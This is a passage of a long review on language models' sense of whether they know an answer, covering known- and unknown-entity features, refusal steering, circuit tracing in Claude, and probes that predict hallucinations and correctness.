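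A feature might score well on players only because it responds to basketball stars. The researchers therefore scored each feature on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. This method selected a known-entity feature in layer 13 and an unknown-entity feature in layer 15.

The known-entity feature is active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature is active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and on "Turquoise Submarine". It is also active on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling that most people would recognise as Michael Jordan.

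The features separate the two groups well but far from perfectly. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested them on 800 entities that weren't used to select them, and found an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. Ferrando and colleagues had also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The equivalent features were active on 55% and 22% in the larger Gemma 2 9B, and on 76% and 13% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Many song titles are common phrases or repeat older titles, which may be why the known-entity feature was active on some new songs.

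The last word of a famous film title is easy to predict from the words before it, so a "known-entity" feature might just be a response to predictable text. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by comparing the features with the predictability of each token in a large sample of web text. The correlations ranged from zero to 0.07 across the three models, so predictability alone can't account for the features, although tokens on which the unknown-entity feature was active tended to be somewhat less predictable.

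### Steering refusals

Gemma 2 comes as a base model, which only continues text, and as a chat model, which Google trained further to answer users' questions. The extra training included examples that encourage the model to decline when it would otherwise make something up. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model but tested their effect on refusals in the chat model.

The researchers asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities of each kind, adding the feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost every question. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a much smaller effect, making refusals only slightly less common. In a separate test, they edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-entity direction,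 and refusals fell sharply.

Steering could also make the model answer or decline individual questions. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent an answer. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

The effect depends on the steering strength, α. One question asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany". At α = 200 it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a piece of a nonsense word. The main experiments used values from 400 to 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the activation vector the model had computed for that token.

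Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused a distinction the base model already made between known and unknown names, and linked it to declining. This would explain why a direction found in the base model affects the chat model's refusals. If chat training had built a new detector for unknown names, the earlier direction would have no particular reason to matter. The distinction is clearly useful in the base model, which can complete a sentence about LeBron James from stored facts but can only guess about Wilson Brown. The weight edit is better evidence of reuse than the steering is, because it removes the direction instead of adding an abnormal amount of it.

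Refusal is one measure of the feeling of knowing. As another, the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on known names weakened this lean, and strengthening the known-entity feature on unknown names increased it a little. The features therefore affect both what the model reports about its knowledge and whether it answers, but the effect on answering is easier to see.

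Gemma 2 9B gave similar results with smaller effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but strengthening the known-entity feature did not lower them.

### Familiarity and factual recall

Ferrando and colleagues found that some attention heads, the units that make up an attention sublayer, carry out the last step of factual recall in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads promote words including "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". The heads attend more to a name when the model knows it.

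Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on a known name reduced this attention, and strengthening the known-entity feature on an unknown name increased it. The researchers steered less strongly here, with α at 100 for the Gemma models, and compared each effect with those of ten random features. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models and more than seven in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown-entity feature worked much better.

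An unfamiliar name may thus both lead to a refusal and reduce how much the model retrieves. This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account of human judgment, in which people search their memories only if the question seems familiar enough. The order also fits, since the features appear a few layers before the heads that extract attributes. But by then the early layers have already added information about the subject to the same vector, so the features may be detecting partial retrieval.

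### Refusal by default in Claude

A few months later, Anthropic's researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to break the model's computation into features, then drew a graph for each prompt showing which features raised or lowered others. They concluded that Claude declines to answer by default and answers only when something suppresses that default (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

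Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, and Claude doesn't recognise the name. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. The name strengthens this second effect, because a first name activates features for unfamiliar names unless something suppresses them. The push towards an apology is stronger, so Claude apologises.

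If the user asks about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate others that represent known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "basketball". Claude declines to answer about Michael Batkin because nothing about his name suppresses the "can't answer" features, so it doesn't need to detect that the name is unfamiliar. Declining by default also seems to be part of the assistant's role, since Claude completes the bare sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

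To test this explanation, the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and Claude named a sport, often chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, although the circuit suggests that this should make declining more likely. The researchers also had to use feature strengths well above those on the original prompts to get interesting effects, and took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

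Besides names, the role a model is playing can lead it to say "I don't know", with no change in what it knows. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to play a preschool student. Asked for the square root of 27, it said it didn't know, although it answers correctly without that instruction. Features for playing a child and a feature for hard problems both strengthened the path to "I don't know". The square root of 25 did not activate the hard-problem feature, and the model answered that question while still playing a child. It became more likely to decline when the researcher activated the feature artificially.

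### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, it replied that it could not name one with confidence.

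On the Batson question, the features for unfamiliar names and "can't answer" were active, but the known-answer features were not. Activating the known-answer features made Claude invent a paper. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were already active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

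Claude apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which shut off the default refusal, and then had to produce some title. Anthropic describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description doesn't quite fit this example, because Claude named a deep learning paper, which was a sensible choice for a deep learning researcher. It probably knew something about Karpathy but didn't know, or couldn't retrieve, the title of a paper he had written.

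The cue familiarity account predicts this kind of mistake, and so does the accessibility account if Karpathy's name led Claude to retrieve associations with deep learning and several famous papers. Anthropic's researchers studied this hallucination as a single case and did not measure how many of Claude's hallucinations arise this way.

### Do models use these features?

Both studies had to push features far beyond their usual values. Edits that large may trigger processes that the model doesn't normally use, so the results may not show how it ordinarily uses those features. In October 2026, Che and Li tested the Gemma features again at values that occur on real questions.

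They first confirmed the original effect. With the published method at α = 400, the chat model declined 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. They then changed only the last token of the name. Raising the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range increased refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant. Raising it to the extreme value that the published method reaches increased them by 12 points, still much less than the original 46, perhaps because the published method also edits the tokens after the name.

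Another test used entities with two names. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as the game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". The common names also produced higher values of the known-entity feature. Copying only that feature's value from the common name to the alias changed accuracy by −0.2 points, which suggests that the feature was not responsible for the extra accuracy. Copying the whole activation at the same token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the full difference.

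A single feature might measure familiarity poorly even if the model uses familiarity. Che and Li therefore also tested a direction that combines many features, which they computed as the average difference between activations for known and unknown entities. They paired questions about known and unknown entities of the same kind and swapped the value of a feature or direction between them. Without any swap, Gemma declined questions about unknown entities more often than questions about known ones by 27.7 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B did so by 44.8. The table gives the share of this gap that each swap produced or removed.

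| What they swapped | Known name given the value of an unknown one: share of the gap produced | Unknown name given the value of a known one: share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, average direction | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, average direction | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two published features had any statistically significant effect. The average directions had much larger effects. In Llama, making a known name look unknown was almost enough to produce the usual rate of refusals, while making an unknown name look known hardly reduced them. In Gemma, making an unknown name look known had the larger effect. Familiarity at the name's last token therefore affects whether these models answer, but does not decide this on its own in either model.

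The small effects may understate the role of familiarity, because Che and Li edited one token in one layer, and a model may hold the same information elsewhere. They illustrate this with a direction that controls the refusal of harmful requests. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, compared with 45 points when it was removed at every token and layer. The original weight edit removed the unknown-entity direction throughout the model, so it could have had a large effect even though a swap at one token did not.

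Smaller replications also suggest that the signal is spread out. The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* found 106 features that were active on Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but on none of the invented names. Removing all of them lowered the model's confidence in "basketball" for Jordan by 1.8 points, less than removing 535 random features did. Doubling the strength of some 4,700 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin made "basketball" the top answer for Batkin. That result is weak evidence about familiarity, because those features presumably include some that represent Jordan's connection with basketball.

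Che and Li mention two further tests from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that best detects invented entities can differ from the one that best controls refusals. Vicentino found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not make its confidence more accurate, and that removing several features at once made the model hallucinate more.

### Newer models

Claude's default refusal may not be typical. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models, including versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. For each question, they compared the scores of two tokens: the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an admission such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the higher-scoring token matched whether the model then answered or admitted it didn't know.

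To find out which parts of a model determine whether it answers, researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP sublayer. They trained the gates to favour answering the answerable questions and admitting ignorance on the rest. Only about 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Those that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Strengthening the parts that favour abstaining hardly reduced these mistakes, even at 1,000 times their normal strength.

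Claude, then, refuses by default unless recognition overrides the refusal, while these models lean towards answering unless a late refusal overrides that. The difference could come from chat training or from the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer, or that came with a text lacking the necessary information. The names in such questions can be familiar, so a check on names would not stop the model from answering.

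Outsiders can't inspect the activations of recent commercial models, but they can ask the models whom they recognise. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names. They also recognised nearly all of the real public figures and recalled their age and gender with more than 97% accuracy, so good knowledge of real people evidently doesn't prevent false recognition.

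### Invented names in long answers

A model may also fail to recognise a name that it has just written. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tried to use this to catch hallucinations. The team included three researchers from the original Gemma study. They collected long answers full of names, dates and citations, and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each item as supported or not. They then trained a probe to predict these marks from the activations at each token, so that it could flag possible hallucinations while the model was still writing. In a second version, they also trained adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

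The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The first column gives the AUROC of the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty, such as how much its answers vary in meaning over repeated attempts.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
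| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by another, with AUROCs typically only 0.02–0.04 lower. The model reading the text had not produced the invented name, so the probe can't depend only on traces of uncertainty from when the name was written. It may respond to whether the reading model recognises the name. The results on mathematics, which usually has no names to recognise, suggest that the probe also detects a more general sign of error.

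These detectors are not yet reliable enough for everyday use. On long answers, the best ones caught about 70% of invented items when set to wrongly flag 10% of real ones. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the web-searching model that supplied the labels found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues also made Llama stop and say "I don't know" whenever the probe flagged something, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount this way eliminated about half of the correct answers.

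The method also has trouble with false connections between real things. Claude wrongly credited the ImageNet paper to Karpathy, and a detector that looks for invented names may miss this error because both the paper and Karpathy exist.

### What counts as known?

"Recognising" a name can mean that the model saw it often in training, or that the model can recall facts about whatever it refers to. The cue familiarity account requires only the first. But Ferrando and colleagues used the second, counting an entity as known only if the model got two facts about it right. A name that appears in thousands of lists without any details would therefore count as unknown. Their features follow the recall of facts at least as closely as familiarity, and the experiment can't separate the two.

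The definition also misclassifies some entities because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model can guess some attributes of an entity it doesn't know and fail on the chosen attributes of one it does know. Discarding the entities in between made the two groups cleaner, but it also removed many names the model knows only a little about, where a sense of familiarity would be most likely to mislead.

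*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, counts an entity as unknown if the model refuses to answer about it. This definition is reasonable for describing what users will see, but using it to explain why the model refuses would be circular.

Some evidence suggests that the signal depends on the form of the name. The same game produced a weaker known-entity signal under its rare alias. The known-entity features were also active on some songs released too late for the models to have learned anything about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that a different measure of familiarity in the Polish Bielik models likewise detects unknown entities rather than missing facts.

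A signal at the name also can't reflect anything that comes later in the sentence, because a transformer computes the activation at each token from only that token and the ones before it. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the activation at "Men" would be the same if the sentence continued with "was catered by" instead. A feature at that point therefore can't be a judgment about whether the model knows the director, as the direct-access account would require. In "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", the relation comes first and could affect the activation at the name, but whether it does can't be determined from labels that treat a whole entity as known or unknown.

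Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal at the last token before the answer, where the model has processed the whole question. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and left out the questions it declined to answer. One feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is active on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

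## What do a model's activations show before it starts to answer?

Unlike the activation at a name, the activation at the end of a question may contain information about the particular answer. Researchers look for this with a question-only probe, which uses that activation to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Such probes work fairly well on factual questions, but what they detect is less clear, because easy questions also tend to be about subjects familiar to the model.

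### Building a question-only probe

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest versions. They took a model's activations at the last token of questions such as what year the politician Thabo Mbeki was born, and averaged them separately for the questions the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

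w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

To score a new question with activation h, they measured how far h lies along this direction from the midpoint m of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (2.5, 1). If a new question has activation (5, 2), subtracting m happens to give (2.5, 1) again, so the score is (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.3. The score is positive, so the question lies on the side of the right answers. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

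Cencerrado and colleagues used a single direction because they wanted to know whether the model represents this information in a simple form. A more flexible classifier might predict better, but it could also derive information that the model itself never computed. The single-direction probe performed well after training on 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the full set of 48,540.

### Earlier probes

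The idea goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to predict P(IK), short for "probability that I know". They added an extra output to the model and sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the model learned to predict a probability. They also trained models to state the probability in words, but this didn't bring the large benefits on new tasks they had hoped for. Training a model to predict P(IK) also alters the model, unlike training a probe on an unchanged one.

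Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, left the question out of the prompt. They gave models the words "This document describes" followed by a subject's name, and trained a probe on the activation at the name's last token to predict what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. They had 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. Across six models, the predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58–0.68. A similar probe predicted how much of a model-written biography would be accurate, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.77 for the two models tested.

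*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested for familiarity directly. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B for more details about BBC news stories from 2020, which were very probably in its training data, and from 2024, after its release. A classifier using the model's activations distinguished the two groups with about 80% accuracy. The researchers matched the groups for length and general meaning, but a classifier might still date a headline by the people and events it mentions, even if the activations held no trace of the model having trained on the story.

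Ji and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict hallucinations on 15 kinds of task, from translation to question answering, with an average accuracy of 84%. Asking the model whether it could respond accurately was almost useless, because the answer was nearly always yes. The classifiers worked on new datasets for the same kind of task but not on other kinds of task. One trained on translation correctly classified only 37.5% of the question-answering items, worse than guessing.

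### From trivia to other questions

A probe may learn the quirks of a single question set, so Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia, and tested it on other material. This included questions about notable people's birth years, the countries that cities belong to, simple sums and Olympic gold medals, as well as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

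They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier given only an OpenAI embedding of the question. The embedding contains information about the question's meaning but not about the model that has to answer it. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
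| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, a more flexible classifier that used only the text predicted errors slightly better than the probe of the model's activations, for all six models. But what the text-only classifier learned from trivia was much less useful on other topics. The probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons on people, cities and medals, all except Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal about the model's competence that the text lacks.

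The probe failed on GSM8K with every model. The same probe ranked simple sums well, so the problem isn't numbers as such. GSM8K's word problems need several steps, and perhaps the activation at the end of the question contains little information about whether the model will make a mistake along the way.

A probe can also rank questions well but classify them poorly if its cut-off was chosen on a different kind of question. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.84, but the cut-off chosen on trivia classified only 50% of them correctly. A probe and cut-off fitted to city questions classified 77% correctly.

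The "correctness direction" depends on which questions it is learned from. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, although those for cities and people were more alike. Cencerrado and colleagues accept that some of these directions reflect dataset features that happen to correlate with right answers. The trivia direction transferred best, probably because trivia questions are so varied.

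Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. These replies counted as wrong in the probe's training, so the probe should give them low scores. But it scored these questions even lower than those the model tried to answer and got wrong, which suggests that the probe also picks up something related to the decision to abstain. The researchers didn't alter the activations to test whether doing so changes the reply.

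The probe's most extreme scores suggest that it may be detecting how well known a person is, though they are only a handful of cases from one model. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. A. A. Milne also scored highly, even though the model's answer for him was off by ten years.

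### Mathematics and code

The familiarity of a name should matter much less on mathematics problems. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming tasks and compared them with two baselines. One used the frequencies of the words in the problem, giving more weight to rarer words, and the other used only the number of words.

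GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, can reason at low, medium or high effort before it answers. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of the probe, followed by that of the word frequencies. The AMC problems come from a competition for secondary school students, and MATH is a large set of problems harder than those in GSM8K.

| Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
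| MATH | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.78 |
| AMC | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.63 |

Where the probe beat the baselines, it did so by only 0.05 to 0.10, so much of what it detects can be predicted from the words of the problem. Sometimes a baseline did better. For single answers from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over the mathematics tests, a baseline using the number of words scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68. On programming tasks with a version of DeepSeek R1, a baseline using word frequencies scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81.

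A probe trained on GSM8K word problems can predict success on them to some extent. The activations therefore contain some signal about success on these problems, even though Cencerrado and colleagues found that the direction learned from trivia failed to predict it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the signal weakens as the model reasons for longer. The average AUROC across several tests fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but this average gives equal weight to a test with only 30 problems, where the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.38. It did not fall on the 5,000 MATH problems. The fall on 2,975 AMC problems is better evidence, and it makes sense that an activation recorded before the model starts reasoning becomes less informative when more reasoning follows.

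The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings based on how students did, so the researchers could compare how hard the problems were for people and for the model. One probe predicted the human ratings from the activations, with rank correlations of 0.83–0.87, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Another predicted how often the model itself would succeed, but less accurately, with correlations of 0.40–0.64. This second probe still predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, so it was detecting more than what students find hard.

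### Three explanations for a good prediction

If a probe gives a high score to the question about Elvis Presley's instrument, it may have detected that the name is familiar to the model, or that the model has already begun to retrieve facts about Presley. Or it may have detected only that the question is easy, since most models can name the instruments famous musicians play.

If a probe on a model's activations predicts errors only by detecting general difficulty, a classifier given only the text, or another model's activations, should predict them equally well. If the probe detects only familiarity, the subject's popularity, or the names in the question without the rest, should work equally well. A probe that separates the facts a model knows about Presley from those it doesn't would be evidence for partial retrieval, since his name is equally familiar in both cases.

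### Predicting errors from the text

Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, argue that their probe detects more than a question's difficulty. On questions about facts in Wikipedia, it predicted errors from the question alone with 70–79% accuracy across 15 models, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the model's answer raised this only to 73–83%. Even without the last three tokens of the input, accuracy was 66–75%, so much of the signal doesn't depend on the complete question.

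To rule out question difficulty as an explanation, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. On medical exam questions with Llama 2 7B, the classifier was 52% accurate using embeddings and 73% accurate using a later layer. The researchers infer that difficulty played no part.

The failure to predict errors from word embeddings is weak evidence that a question's text gives no clue to its difficulty. Difficulty often depends on how the words combine, but word embeddings represent each token separately. The classifier also received only a summary of those embeddings, such as their average or just the last one, and the last token of a question may carry almost no information about its content. The result comes from one model and one dataset.

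Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a better text-only control in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They gave each question to a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which can represent a question's topic and form but presumably stores few facts. A classifier that used only the encoder's output predicted Llama 3 8B's errors with AUROCs of 0.67–0.83 on six datasets.

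The text of a question can help a classifier predict the model's errors in several ways. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the topic alone predicts many errors. A question with two possible answers is easier to guess than an open one. Some answer keys are incomplete. One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that names another of his fields is marked wrong. The classifier can learn which topics have this problem.

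Seo and colleagues then removed questions with two options, or tested on topics absent from training. They also told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens as a signal that needs no activations. The table gives AUROCs for all three methods.

| Questions | Text only | Probe | First-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
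| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka, new topics and no two-option questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Most of the probe's success on the original ParaRel questions could have come from the text of the questions. Once the shortcuts in the text were removed, the probe did worse overall, but its lead over the text-only classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13. The first-token probability then did slightly better than the probe on all three datasets. This result is relevant to the accessibility account because the probability reflects how strongly the model favors some answer, whether or not it is right.

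Seo and colleagues attribute the probe's AUROC advantage over the small text encoder to self-awareness. But subtracting one AUROC from another doesn't isolate its contribution. The encoder may also lack information about which names are famous, so the probe's advantage could come from familiarity as well as retrieval.

Text-only baselines also matter for probes that use activations recorded after the answer. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as these probes did.

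### Popularity and names

Gottesman and Geva compared their probe with the number of times people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Page views correlated with the models' accuracy at only 0.25–0.32, less than half as strongly as the probe did in most cases.

The comparison somewhat understates how well popularity predicts accuracy, because a few pages get vastly more views than the rest while accuracy can't exceed 100%. Using the logarithm of page views, with a threshold, reduces this problem. For biographies written by Vicuna 13B, it raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.65, close to the probe's 0.66. Gottesman and Geva report that the probe kept a clearer lead in every other case. But page views measure what people look up, not how often a name appeared in a model's training text, so the probe may simply be a better measure of the model's familiarity with the name.

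Further training Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects raised the probe's scores for those subjects, while scores for others tended to fall. The probe thus tracks changes within a single model. However, training on an article both makes a subject's name more familiar and teaches the model facts about the subject, so this result doesn't separate the two effects.

In another check, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses" followed by a list. They trained probes on the activations for this text to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes kept 54% of the original advantage over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA.

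This result shows that the grammar of a factual question adds fairly little, but it doesn't isolate familiarity with the concepts, which is how Ashuach and colleagues explain it. A list of nouns often makes the question clear. A model that reads "This text discusses capital and Australia" could infer what is being asked and begin to retrieve Canberra, or mistakenly Sydney. On GSM8K, where the nouns may be no more informative than "savings account", the probe fell to chance.

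Ji and colleagues tested perplexity as a measure of how familiar a whole query is to a model. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text predictable, as it would if it had often seen similar text. A simple cut-off on perplexity predicted hallucinations with 92% accuracy when the task was to turn data into text, but it was no guide in translation, where its accuracy was 50% and their probe's was 77%.

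### Other models' activations

If a probe detects only that a question is hard, another model's activations should work just as well. Ji and colleagues used Mistral 7B's activations to predict Llama 2's hallucinations on question answering with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 82.6% using Llama 2's own activations. On three other tasks, accuracy fell by between 1.7 and 3.8 percentage points. So most of what the probe used wasn't specific to Llama 2. Similarly, when a model has to name a word from its definition, other models' errors predict its failures better than a probe does.

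Ashuach and colleagues repeated this comparison with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On complete test sets, a probe on a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than the best probe on another model's activations. The researchers suspected that the comparison hid a real difference, because pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Anything in Gemma's activations that predicts Gemma's success will therefore usually predict Llama's too.

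They therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only where the two models disagreed. If Llama correctly answers where a pianist was born and Gemma doesn't, the general difficulty of the question can't explain the difference. On these questions, a model's own activations were better than another model's at predicting whether its factual answers would be correct. In a version of the test that also included the larger Qwen 3 32B, the advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA was 0.015–0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, and up to 0.081 at individual layers. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

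This test may put the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because if that probe relies on signs of Gemma's own success, it will be wrong exactly where Gemma and Llama disagree. But it could only be misled this way if Gemma's activations contained something specific to what Gemma knows. Either way, the result is evidence that models represent something about their own factual knowledge besides the question's difficulty, although the effect is small.

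That model-specific part could still be familiarity, since models learn from different texts and a name familiar to one may be new to another. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects memory retrieval, because the advantage was absent in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. But the features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B were also clearest about a third of the way through, so the signal's depth doesn't favour retrieval over familiarity.

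Comparing questions about the same subject would be more informative, but these datasets and probes were not built for it. Gottesman and Geva's probe receives only the subject's name, so it must give the same score to every question about Presley. The sets of notable people and cities contain the same question for every subject, so a probe can succeed on them by detecting which subjects are well known. Probes also tend to fail to detect wrong answers that draw on real associations with the subject. This would be expected whether they detect familiarity or how much comes to mind.

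## What changes a model's judgment that it can answer?

Probes can't show which information a model uses to judge whether it can answer. Psychologists got more direct evidence from people by changing one thing at a time and seeing how their judgments changed. Fu and colleagues did much the same with language models. They put extra text before questions, looked for questions on which a model kept giving the same wrong answer, showed a model more and more of its own reasoning, and taught models new facts. The results are hard to reconcile with the direct-access account. Most fit cue familiarity and accessibility equally well, and some may be side effects of how the researchers trained the model.

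### Illusions and omissions

Fu and colleagues measured the judgment with the answerability score J, which is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They compared J with whether the model answered correctly. Counting a J above 0.5 as a "yes" gives two error rates. The illusion rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that get a "yes", and the omission rate is the share of correctly answered questions that get a "no".

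Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and is also asked whether it can answer each one. If it outputs "yes" for 30 of the 40 it gets wrong, its illusion rate is 75%. If it outputs "no" for 6 of the 60 it gets right, its omission rate is 10%. Both rates are needed to assess its judgment, because a model that always output "yes" would have an omission rate of 0% but an illusion rate of 100%.

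Before extra training, Qwen2.5-7B had an illusion rate of 68% and an omission rate of 12% on 1,000 trivia questions. Its J distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69.

For the experiments with added text, repeated wrong answers and revealed reasoning, Fu and colleagues used a version of this model with an adapter trained to make the judgment. They trained the adapter on questions labelled by whether the model had answered them correctly, so it could have learned to use any cue that usually goes with right answers, even if the original model didn't use it. They acknowledge that they didn't run the same tests on the original model, so they can't say whether training created the sensitivity to such cues or preserved it.

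### Text before the question

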